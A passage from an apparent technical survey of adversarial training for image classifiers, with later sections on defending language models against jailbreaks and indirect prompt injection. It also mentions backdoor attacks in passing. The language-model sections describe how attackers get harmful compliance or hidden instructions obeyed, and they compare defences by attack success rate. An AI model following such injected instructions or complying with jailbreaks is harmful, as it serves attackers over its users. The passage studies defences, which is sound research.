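When the starting model isn't robust, scheduling the perturbation budget can make a far larger difference than any of these scores. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of six standard models on five small datasets. Adversarial training at the full budget from the first epoch often failed altogether. It delayed learning of the new task, sometimes for more than 30 of the 50 epochs, and longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

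Their remedy is to train on clean images until epoch T₁, raise the budget steadily until epoch T₂, and keep it at the target ε afterwards. Between the two epochs, the budget at epoch t is

ε(t) = ε · (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁)

With their settings of T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 and a target of 8/255, the budget at epoch 22 is 3.2/255. These are the results for a Swin transformer under AutoAttack, in per cent:

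| Dataset and budget | Clean, fixed budget | Clean, gradual budget | AutoAttack, fixed budget | AutoAttack, gradual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 4/255 | 7.7 | 73.8 | 3.3 | 31.4 |
| Aircraft, 8/255 | 4.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 21.5 |
| Cars, 4/255 | 60.2 | 84.7 | 29.9 | 42.0 |
| Cars, 8/255 | 6.5 | 78.0 | 2.4 | 22.9 |

The gradual schedule raised clean accuracy for every model on every dataset. Under a ten-step gradient attack, it gave higher robust accuracy in 21 of 30 cases at 4/255 and in 27 of 30 at 8/255. The exceptions were cases where the fixed budget already worked reasonably well, so the gradual schedule mainly prevents failures.

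Accuracy depends heavily on the schedule. On the cars dataset at 4/255, switching abruptly from clean images to the full budget at epoch 12 left the Swin transformer with 1.9% clean accuracy. Raising the budget between epochs 5 and 25 gave 48.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 43.2% from the standard settings.

These gains of 12 to 28 points at 4/255 don't carry over directly to CLAT and SAFER, which start their selective phase from models that have already had adversarial training. With robust starting models, the gradual schedule usually raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. On the aircraft dataset at 4/255, for example, a robust Swin transformer reached 56.5% under attack with a fixed budget and 49.9% with the gradual one. Because the schedule can change accuracy by several points, it has to be the same in both arms of any test of a layer score. RiFT's results come after ten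 extra epochs, and CLAT and SAFER change what they train partway through a run. Of the three, only CLAT and SAFER have a random-layer control on the same schedule, and only SAFER's gives a clear result.

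## Choosing and weighting training examples by boundary distance

An engineer can also concentrate training on certain images instead of certain layers, and boundary distance seems a natural way to choose them. At a budget of 8/255, almost any attack succeeds on an image with an input margin of 1/255. An image with a margin of 20/255 is already safe, so further training on it may be wasted.

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) add an argument based on limited network capacity. In their tests, even large networks hardly reached zero error on adversarial training images within 100 epochs, though they fit clean images easily. As training continues, more images withstand the attack, until these safe images make up most of the training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting late in adversarial training to this imbalance.

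The opposing view is that some images belong near the boundary, and that forcing large margins on them lowers clean accuracy. For example, if a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by at most 10/255 in any colour value, the boundary has to pass between them. Their margins then can't add up to more than 10/255, so they can't both be robust to changes of 8/255. Earlier work cited by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the classes in benchmark datasets are well separated, so on CIFAR-10 the conflict probably comes from limits on what networks can learn, not from the images.

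### Weighting images by the number of attack steps

The method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, GAIRAT, estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting PGD steps, much as EBD-2 does. The count κ is the number of steps during which the network still gives the correct label, out of a maximum of K. The image's weight in the loss is

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

and the program then divides each weight by the sum over the batch. The constant λ shifts the curve. A very large λ gives every image the same weight, which is ordinary adversarial training.

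With K = 10 and λ = 0, three images that withstand the attack for 2, 5 and 10 steps get these weights:

| Steps withstood (κ) | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9975 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 33.4% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.003% |

Ordinary adversarial training would give each image a third. GAIRAT practically ignores the image that withstood all ten steps.

The step count is also a poor measure of distance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used a budget of 0.031 and steps of 0.007, so an attack that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge of the budget on its fifth step. Counts above five measure how long the attack searched along the edge rather than the distance to the boundary. EBD-2 avoids this problem by taking much smaller steps.

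GAIRAT appeared to improve robustness when tested with PGD. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer WideResNet trained with GAIRAT kept 57.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was only 1.2 points lower. With 40 steps and five random starts, the gain in accuracy under attack was 4.3 points.

The paper already contained signs of trouble. Its appendix notes that accuracy fell to around 40% under the CW attack, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attributed to training on PGD examples alone. They ran AutoAttack only on a variant that used 500,000 extra images and also trained on CW examples. That variant scored 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the same kind of training without the weights.

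### Why GAIRAT failed under stronger attacks

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the network's logits by 10 while computing the PGD attack. Scaling the logits doesn't change any prediction, but the modified attack reduced GAIRAT's accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. When each network is tested with whichever attack lowers its accuracy more, GAIRAT scores about three points below the ordinary network.

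Hitaj and colleagues explain that scaling restores a stronger gradient. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, though, so a change in the gradient's direction is probably more important than a change in its size. With f for the logits, p for the predicted probabilities and y for the correct class, the gradient that PGD follows is

∇L = Σ pₖ · ∇(fₖ − f_y), summed over the rival classes k

The attack therefore pushes towards every rival class at once, in proportion to each one's probability. If two rivals have logits of 0.8 and 0.5, the first gets only 1.35 times the weight of the second. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises that ratio to 20, and the attack concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach. GAIRAT gives safe images almost no weight, so training does little to widen their logit gaps. Small gaps would spread the PGD attack over many classes.

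This is a kind of gradient masking that evaluators can easily miss. Hitaj and colleagues note that running PGD for 200 small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so the attack seemed to have converged.

AutoAttack confirmed the failure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each method, and tested it at 8/255. MAIL is their own replacement for GAIRAT, which they combined with both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

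| Training | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL, ordinary | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| MAIL, TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

GAIRAT gains 5.9 points under PGD but loses 11.6 under AutoAttack. The gain under PGD does not reflect any real improvement in robustness, and weighting the training examples has made the network much easier to fool.

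### Probabilistic margins

Wang, Liu and colleagues blame the step count. The count takes only a few values, so images that differ a lot can share a count. It also depends on the path the attack takes. One of their training images withstood all 50 steps of PGD, so GAIRAT would have treated it as safe. But PGD had stalled at about the 14th step, and an attack with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the network on the same image at the 15th.

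MAIL replaces the count with the probability margin (PM), the correct class's lead over its nearest rival in predicted probability. The weight is

w = sigmoid(−γ · (PM − β))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), β sets which margins count as small, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows. The program can compute the margin on the clean image or on its adversarial version. Wang, Liu and colleagues mostly use the adversarial version, so the weight still depends on where the attack ends, though not on how it got there.

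The two versions of MAIL differ greatly in how much weight they give safe images. For three attacked images with margins of −0.6, 0 and 0.6, the settings for TRADES (γ = 2, β = 0) assign 51%, 33% and 15% of the total weight. The settings for ordinary adversarial training (γ = 10, β = −0.5) assign 99% to the first image and almost nothing to the third.

They also differ in how they perform under AutoAttack:

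| Network and data | Ordinary | GAIRAT | MAIL, ordinary | TRADES | MAIL, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.90 | 33.35 | 44.22 | 48.10 | 50.60 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 48.46 | 40.30 | 47.10 | 53.40 | 53.90 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.76 | 17.54 | 22.44 | 24.90 | 24.80 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 46.58 | 37.00 | 41.12 | 45.74 | 49.10 |

When added to ordinary adversarial training, MAIL loses much less accuracy than GAIRAT but still does worse than no weights in every row. Added to TRADES, it gains 2.5 and 3.4 points in two cases, 0.5 in another and nothing on CIFAR-100. It lowers the accuracy of MART, another variant of adversarial training, from 48.40% to 47.20%, even with the gentler weights. So under AutoAttack, reweighting helps only with TRADES, and the gains are uneven.

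MAIL reduced the clean accuracy of TRADES by 0.6 to 4.0 points in all four cases. Raising the robustness weight in TRADES might give the same result, but this probably isn't the whole explanation for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Another group trained the same network with TRADES on the same schedule and reached 81.57% on clean images but only 48.33% under AutoAttack.

The diagnosis itself is open to doubt, because ignoring too many images may have hurt GAIRAT more than measuring their distances crudely did. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried a version of MAIL with TRADES that used only two weights, one four times the other, depending on whether the margin was above or below a threshold. It scored 50.30% under AutoAttack and the continuous version scored 50.60%, so a coarse measure of distance works about as well as a fine one. If the threshold was zero, as in the continuous version, the rule just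 gave extra weight to images on which the attack had succeeded. A third version that gave some images no weight scored only 43.40%.

### Enlarging the margin directly

Weights change how much an image counts but don't aim for any particular margin. To train on the margin itself, a program has to know how the boundary moves when the weights change. Let g be the logit gap between the correct class and its nearest rival. At the boundary point closest to the image, g is zero. If an update raises g at that point by a small amount Δg, the boundary moves away from the image by about

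Δg / ‖∇g‖

where ∇g is the gradient with respect to the image, and its norm is the ℓ1 norm when distances are in ℓ∞. For the toy classifier, the relation is exact. Its original input has an ℓ∞ margin of 0.7/6, and adding 0.06 to every score raises this to 0.76/6, an increase of 0.06/6 = 0.01.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, used this relation to build Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA). To increase an image's margin, the program lowers the loss at the image's nearest boundary point:

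1. Attack each correctly classified image with PGD.
2. Search along the line from the image to the attacked version, or beyond it, for the point where the prediction changes.
3. If that point is closer than a limit d_max, train on it.
4. Also train on the clean images, including those the network gets wrong.

Each image therefore has its own perturbation budget, which grows with its margin. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same budget for all images. Ding and colleagues prove that when the budget is larger than an image's margin, ordinary training increases only an upper bound on the margin, so the margin itself can shrink. In a test with ℓ2 distances on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 after ordinary adversarial training, compared with 20.4% after MMA.

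The effect on robust accuracy at the usual budget was much smaller. Ding and colleagues counted an image as robust only if it survived ten PGD attacks on the model and hundreds of others built against different models. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 are in per cent:

| Training | Clean images | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, budget 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| Ordinary, budget 16/255 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
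| MMA, limit 20/255 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 |
| MMA, limit 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

MMA's main advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen setting. It still gave a usable model with a limit of 32/255, whereas ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 24/255 failed, with 10.9% clean accuracy. Raising the budget gradually over 50 epochs prevented that failure, but clean accuracy reached only 58.4%. At 8/255, MMA leads ordinary adversarial training by less than a point and trails TRADES by almost six.

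That lead may not hold under AutoAttack. Ngnawé and colleagues tested a WideResNet-28-4, probably an MMA model, that has a robust accuracy of 41.4%, about six points below the PGD figures in the table. Ordinary adversarial training also loses several points under AutoAttack, so a fair comparison would test both models in the same way.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, used the same relation to track how the boundary moves. They gave two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained, a single step of ordinary adversarial training. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step had used those images. A single batch is a small sample, but the two percentages are close.

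Their method, DyART, tries to settle such conflicts in favour of the most fragile images. An image with margin R adds a cost of

h(R) = (1/α) · e^(−αR)

if R is below a threshold, and nothing otherwise. The reward for increasing a margin slightly is e^(−αR), so it is larger for small margins. With α = 100, for example, an image with a margin of 2/255 counts 4.8 times as much as one with a margin of 6/255. Finding each exact margin would take too long during training, so DyART uses an approximation that is never larger than the true margin.

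Xu and colleagues report better robustness than earlier defences at several budgets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The other margin-trained network in the tests by Ngnawé and colleagues, a WideResNet-28-10, is probably a DyART model. Its robust accuracy of 63.9% is far above the MMA model's, so margin training is at least compatible with high accuracy under strong attack. We can't tell from that figure alone how much the margin objective contributed, because the two networks differ in size and may differ in training data.

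### The case for moderate margins

In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) argue that ordinary adversarial training already pushes the boundary too far from some images. When they increased the training budget, robust accuracy rose by less and less while clean accuracy kept falling. They attribute this to images near the boundary, whose adversarial versions land among clean images of another class.

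The MMAT method sorts images into three groups by distance from the boundary and attacks them during training with budgets of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255, using the smallest budget for the closest group. It does not attack images that the network already gets wrong. To save time, it sorts by the highest logit instead of the true margin. The loss also includes a term that pulls the network's logits on clean images towards those of a teacher model trained adversarially with a smaller budget.

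GAIRAT increases the weight of fragile images, while MMAT reduces the size of their perturbations, so these changes don't conflict. MMA also starts fragile images on small perturbations. The methods do differ on whether training should then keep increasing these images' margins.

These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a similar network on SVHN, in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, clean | SVHN, AutoAttack |
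|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.50 | 52.69 | 47.67 | 92.47 | 50.12 |
| TRADES | 81.57 | 52.90 | 48.33 | 91.25 | 53.44 |
| MMAT | 85.32 | 55.58 | 48.49 | 93.45 | 52.13 |

On CIFAR-10, MMAT gains 2.9 points over ordinary training under PGD but only 0.8 under AutoAttack. Its 1.8-point gain in clean accuracy is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any attack. On SVHN, MMAT gains 2.0 points under AutoAttack, but TRADES does better.

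It is less clear that moderate margins produce these gains. Changing the closest group's budget from 3/255 to 7/255 changed accuracy under PGD by only half a point, and clean accuracy was highest at 5/255. If large perturbations of fragile images caused the loss of clean accuracy, the budget should have mattered more. Putting more images in the closest group had a larger effect, but it traded robustness for clean accuracy, which rose by up to 2.4 points while accuracy under PGD fell by 3.5. The teacher may be responsible for much of the improvement.

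### From training to fine-tuning

The main experiments on GAIRAT, MAIL, MMA and MMAT train networks from scratch, so they don't show whether the methods would improve a finished model. GAIRAT and MAIL come closest to fine-tuning, because they weight images equally at first, when distances mean little, and reweight them later. GAIRAT began reweighting after 60 of 120 epochs in the WideResNet experiment, and MAIL after 74 epochs. From then on, each method in effect fine-tunes an adversarially trained network, while the control continues with equal weights. But reweighting begins at the same time as a sharp drop in the learning rate, which also alters robustness. A finished model would already have gone through that drop.

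Software-testing researchers address the same problem by starting with a trained network, searching for inputs that expose its errors, and retraining it on those inputs. They usually guided the search with neuron coverage, which gave the poor results already described.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, replace coverage with scores based on the loss. The simpler score is the loss itself. The other, first-order loss, estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget. For an original image x₀, a test input x and the gradient v of the loss at x, the ℓ∞ version is

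FOL = ε‖v‖₁ − (x − x₀) · v

Suppose an image has two values, the budget is 0.1, the gradient is (3, −1), and the test input has moved by (0.1, 0.05). The score is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. If the gradient stayed constant, moving the second value to the other end of its range, −0.1, would raise the loss by 0.15 and reduce the score to zero. A low score therefore means the input is already close to the worst case.

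The ℓ2 version in the paper is ε‖v‖₂. It leaves out the second term because the paper's derivation measures the budget from the test input instead of the original image. Without that term, the score no longer shows whether the input has reached the worst case, and it is low wherever the gradient is small, including where the network masks its gradients.

RobOT uses these scores to generate test inputs, adds the inputs to the training data and retrains, repeating the cycle until the network reaches a required accuracy under attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that it increased robustness by 67.02%, which was 50.65% more than DeepGini, a method for prioritising test inputs. They started from standard models and measured robustness with FGSM and PGD. Almost any training on adversarial examples improves a standard model under those attacks, so a comparison with ordinary adversarial training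 for the same amount of time would be a stronger test.

### Searching with two models

Dai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *TWINFUZZ*, start from networks that have already had some adversarial training and fine-tune them, which makes their experiment the most direct test of choosing inputs near the boundary. Their method uses the network under test and a second, more vulnerable one:

1. Generate adversarial examples with a standard attack.
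2. Keep those on which the two networks give the same answer.
3. Discard any that look too different from the original image.
4. Change the rest step by step to raise the first-order loss, the ordinary loss and the entropy of the network's prediction.
5. Fine-tune the first network on the results.

Step 2 assumes that an adversarial example usually fools the vulnerable network, so if the stronger network agrees with it, the input probably lies near the stronger network's boundary. But the two networks can also agree on an input deep inside the wrong class, so agreement doesn't measure distance. Step 4 doesn't consistently target the boundary either, because entropy is highest where classes tie, while a higher loss pushes the input past the tie. Step 4 also tries to increase the ℓ2 form of first-order loss, although RobOT treats a low value as the sign of a strong adversarial example.

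Dai and colleagues compared their method with RobOT and three coverage-guided methods. Each method started from the same examples and generated 10% as many test cases as there were training examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 11 combinations of network and dataset. MIM is BIM with momentum.

| Inputs used for fine-tuning | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 28.6 | 48.1 | 45.5 |
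| DeepXplore (coverage) | 24.5 | 24.3 | 23.8 |
| DLFuzz (coverage) | 25.8 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| ADAPT (coverage) | 34.8 | 41.5 | 39.9 |
| RobOT | 46.9 | 54.8 | 53.5 |
| TwinFuzz | 65.8 | 66.3 | 67.0 |

Fine-tuning on coverage-guided inputs mostly made the networks worse. This agrees with earlier studies of coverage and extends them to networks that were already somewhat robust. RobOT and TwinFuzz both improved accuracy, and TwinFuzz was still 13 to 17 points ahead of RobOT when the test attack differed from the one that supplied the starting examples. Removing TwinFuzz's agreement filter lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 points, so the filter seems to help, whatever kind of inputs it selects.

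These gains seem too large to be real robustness. Dai and colleagues state no perturbation budget and didn't use AutoAttack. The DeepFool figures are especially odd. DeepFool has no fixed budget, so a network attacked afresh should misclassify almost every image unless the evaluator limits the perturbation or stops the attack early. An accuracy of 65.8% suggests that the test examples were built against a different or earlier network. Such examples lie just across that network's boundary, so fine-tuning only has to shift the boundary slightly for many of them to be classified correctly again.

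The comparison also lacks a control network fine-tuned on the same number of new PGD examples without any selection. Adding this control, and running new AutoAttack attacks on every fine-tuned network at a stated budget, would show whether searching near the boundary improves on ordinary adversarial fine-tuning.

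## Internal measures and fine-tuning in language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token the model reads, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, the counterpart of an image classifier's feature vector. The model uses the last hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary, then uses those scores to choose the next token.

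Choosing a token is still classification, with tens of thousands of classes or more, but a single wrong token is rarely the failure that matters. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model complies instead of refusing. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, and the model follows it while working for someone else. Many different responses would count as failures, so the boundary between safe and failed responses can't be defined as the point where two particular logits are equal.

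The input also differs, because a word can't be changed by 8/255 as a pixel value can, and an attacker who writes the whole message has no reason to keep the changes small. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful response, and usually have another model judge which responses are harmful. The rate depends heavily on the judge. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate across ten unmodified models of 44.5% according to one judge and 17.0% according to another. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0%, so evaluations also need to count refusals of harmless requests.

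### Scoring the neurons that support refusal

One way to find safety-related neurons is to compare a safety-trained model with the model it came from. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a score from 2024 that averages the absolute difference between a neuron's activations in the two models over a set of harmful prompts. This is neuron sensitivity, but comparing two models instead of two inputs. The score identifies neurons whose activations changed with safety training, which are not necessarily the neurons an attack exploits.

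Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NeuronTune*, bring the attack into the score:

1. Give the model a harmful question alone, and record the neuron's activation, v₀.
2. Add an adversarial prompt to the question, and record the new activation, v₁.
3. Keep the adversarial prompt in place, move this one activation gradually from v₀ to v₁, and add up the gradient of P, the probability of a safe response.

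The neuron's score is

C = (v₁ − v₀) · ∫₀¹ P′(v₀ + α(v₁ − v₀)) dα

Integrating a slope gives the total change, so the score equals P(v₁) − P(v₀), the amount that the neuron's own reaction to the attack adds to the probability of a safe response. The score avoids two weaknesses of neuron sensitivity because it doesn't change when the neuron is rescaled and doesn't count movement that has no effect on the response.

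Pan and colleagues select the neurons with the highest scores, but the sign of the score can exclude neurons that an attack depends on. Suppose the probability of a safe response under attack is 0.10. Restoring one neuron to its activation without the attack lowers the probability to 0.06, so its score is 0.04. Restoring a second neuron, which the attack has silenced, raises the probability to 0.30, so its score is −0.20. The method would select the first neuron and leave out the second, although the second accounts for much more of the attack's success.

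They find "utility" neurons in a similar way, from the gradient of the likelihood of good answers to harmless questions.

### How NeuronTune adjusts the neurons

NeuronTune freezes the model's weights and gives each selected neuron a factor that multiplies its activation. It trains the factors by meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a little further training works well:

1. Copy the factors, and adjust the copy on a small set of harmful and harmless examples.
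2. Measure the adjusted copy's loss on a separate set, as λ times the safety loss plus (1 − λ) times the utility loss.
3. Change the original factors to reduce that loss, and repeat.

Between 64 and 104 neurons were on both lists. The two objectives pull these neurons' factors in opposite directions, so the factors tend to end up near 1.

The table compares NeuronTune with three other methods. DINM edits some or all of the weights in a layer, SCANS adds a steering vector to the hidden states, and CAVGAN uses the model's internal boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused under attack, then the percentage of harmless requests refused. DINM's figures for Llama-3.1 come from editing 5% of the layer's weights. Editing all of them made the model refuse every harmful request under attack, but also 98% of harmless ones.

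| Model | Unmodified | DINM | SCANS | CAVGAN | NeuronTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.6 / 1 | 91.0 / 41 | 97.9 / 1 | 84.4 / 20 | 91.6 / 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 / 2 | 42.7 / 4 | 99.3 / 0 | 30.7 / 3 | 49.7 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9 / 3 | 91.8 / 57 | 35.9 / 0 | 40.8 / 13 | 53.1 / 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.0 / 2 | 46.0 / 6 | 45.3 / 3 | 58.8 / 11 | 65.0 / 4 |

NeuronTune substantially increases refusals of harmful requests, with little effect on harmless ones. SCANS looks better on Llama-3.1, but the entropy of the model's text fell from over 6 bits to about 1.5, a sign of repetitive output. With NeuronTune, the three newer models still do not refuse 35% to 50% of the attacked requests. NeuronTune also lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, from 64.4% to 60.9%.

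The gains were much smaller on other data. Pan and colleagues combine refusal rates and text entropy into one score between 0 and 1. NeuronTune raised Llama-3.1's score from 0.660 to 0.722 on the data in the table, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 on medical requests of a kind not used in training.

Choosing neurons by attribution seems to matter. Without it, Llama-3.1 refused only 8.5% of attacked requests, fewer than the unmodified model. But the paper doesn't specify which neurons replaced the attributed ones, so they may not have been chosen at random, as the comparison requires. The number of neurons also has a large effect. With 500 utility neurons, increasing the safety neurons from 500 to 2,000 raised refusals under attack from 41.3% to 83.7%, while the entropy of the responses to those requests fell from 5.3 to 3.3 bits.

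### Fine-tuning only the selected neurons

NeST changes only the weights of selected neurons. For each layer, Behrouzi and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a prompt is harmful. They select the neurons whose positive probe weights are more than three standard deviations above the layer's average, group neurons that respond to similar prompts, and train one shared weight update per group. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, and include no jailbreaks.

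These results are averages across ten text models. LoRA is a baseline that trains few parameters but doesn't select neurons. SN-Tune is an earlier method that also trains safety neurons.

| Training | Parameters trained (millions) | Attack success, first judge (%) | Attack success, second judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.5 | 17.0 |
| All parameters | 7,616.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| LoRA | 4.1 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
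| SN-Tune | 115.8 | 50.4 | 11.2 |
| NeST | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

NeST comes close to full fine-tuning while training a tiny fraction of the parameters, but it is less clear that the probe's choice of neurons is the reason. NeST's lead over LoRA is 6.5 points with the first judge and 0.5 with the second, and no version trains an equal number of random neurons for comparison. Lowering the selection threshold to two standard deviations halved the attack success rate to 0.54%, and raising the threshold to four increased the rate to 3.7%. But a lower threshold selects more neurons, and training more neurons would probably reduce the rate even if it didn't matter which ones were chosen. The probe's weights also depend on the scale of each neuron's activations, and standardising the weights within a layer doesn't correct for that.

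The attacks were weak by the standards of image research. Most were fixed prompts not adapted to the fine-tuned models, and Behrouzi and colleagues exclude attackers who can compute gradients. They ran one search that adapts prompts to the model's answers. On Phi-4, NeST reduced the search's success rate from 0.78% to 0.03%, but the search so rarely succeeded on the original model that this result is little evidence about the defence.

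The models' average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. They refused only 0.9% of harmless questions, but the questions came from the same collection as the harmless training examples and were not borderline cases.

### How far hidden states shift

Measures similar to the spread and movement of activations can be taken from a language model's hidden states. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares the average size of hidden states on ordinary and jailbreak prompts, layer by layer. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) measures how well a linear probe separates harmful from harmless prompts. Disguising the prompts raised the probe's error rate tenfold, to about 20%.

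A shift in hidden states is harder to interpret in a language model than in an image classifier. An adversarial image looks almost the same as the original, so any large internal change is suspicious. A jailbreak prompt may be longer than the plain request and written in a different style, and either difference would change the hidden states even without an attack. Applying the same jailbreak wording to harmless requests would provide a control.

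There is limited evidence that larger internal shifts accompany successful attacks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested four measures on 30 pairs of clean and attacked prompts. Only one, the change in the paths along which the model processes the prompt, was significantly correlated with success (r = 0.46). Just four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so a few different outcomes could have changed the result.

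Shifts in hidden states between layers predict which layers fine-tuning will rely on most. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) measured how similar each layer's hidden states were to those of its neighbours before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they restored groups of layers to their old weights and measured the loss. Across five models and five datasets, the rank correlation between similarity and loss was between −0.51 and −0.97, so restoring layers with larger shifts tended to give a higher loss. Freezing the layers with the largest shifts cut the success of backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in the training data, by up to 40%. They didn't test adversarial prompts.

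### Training against perturbed hidden states

Text has no perturbation budget, but a hidden state is a list of numbers, so a training program can attack it much as PGD attacks an image. This is latent adversarial training. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses as a baseline, the program solves

min over θ, max over δ of L(safe response) − L(harmful response), with ‖δ‖₂ < 6

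where θ is the weights, δ is added to the hidden states at four places in the network, and L is the loss on a given response. The inner attack takes 16 steps of PGD to make the harmful response likelier and the safe one less likely. The outer step trains the model to give the safe response anyway.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, object that aiming at one fixed harmful response prepares the model for only one kind of failure. Their attack instead learns many directions at once. It adds each direction to an early layer and measures the average shift this causes in a later layer over a batch of harmful prompts. It then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is larger when the shifts are large and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 in the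 same direction give a nuclear norm of 3√2 ≈ 4.2, while two at right angles give 6.

The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the directions and to keep its original answers to harmless ones. The table gives the average harmfulness score over seven attacks, calculated from the published results, and the percentage of harmless but borderline requests that were refused. Lower is better for both. DAT had the lowest average harmfulness of the four earlier methods tested.

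| Model | Measure | Unmodified | Fixed target | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmfulness | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| | Borderline refusals | 5.6 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmfulness | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| | Borderline refusals | 10.0 | 38.4 | 27.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Harmfulness | 50.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| | Borderline refusals | 1.2 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

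The new method has the lowest harmfulness on all three models, though on Llama nearly three-quarters of its lead over DAT comes from one attack that disguises requests as code. Models fine-tuned with the method also refuse at least about twice as many borderline requests as the unmodified models.

Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of directions. In a test on Qwen, 64 dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, and both did better than a single targeted direction. They didn't include a version with 64 similar directions, which would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of number. They also measured how unlikely a refusal became under all 512 directions, and this internal measure broadly agreed with the harmfulness scores. However, this comparison covers only four versions of one model, one of which had trained on the same directions used for the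 measurement.

### Distance to a probe's boundary

A linear probe also supplies a boundary from which to measure distance. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains one to detect whether a model has read an injected instruction, using the hidden state just before the model starts to answer. The probe computes

z = w · h + b

and its boundary is where z = 0. As with any linear classifier, the shortest way there is parallel to w, and a step of length r in that direction changes z by r‖w‖₂. The distance from the hidden state h to the boundary is therefore

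|w · h + b| / ‖w‖₂

With w = (3, 4) and z = 2, the distance is 2/5 = 0.4.

The probe in that paper first divides each entry of the hidden state by its standard deviation, so the distance depends on whether it is measured in the scaled or the original units. If the two standard deviations are 1 and 10, the weights on the original entries are 3 and 0.4, and the distance in the original units is 2/3.03 ≈ 0.66.

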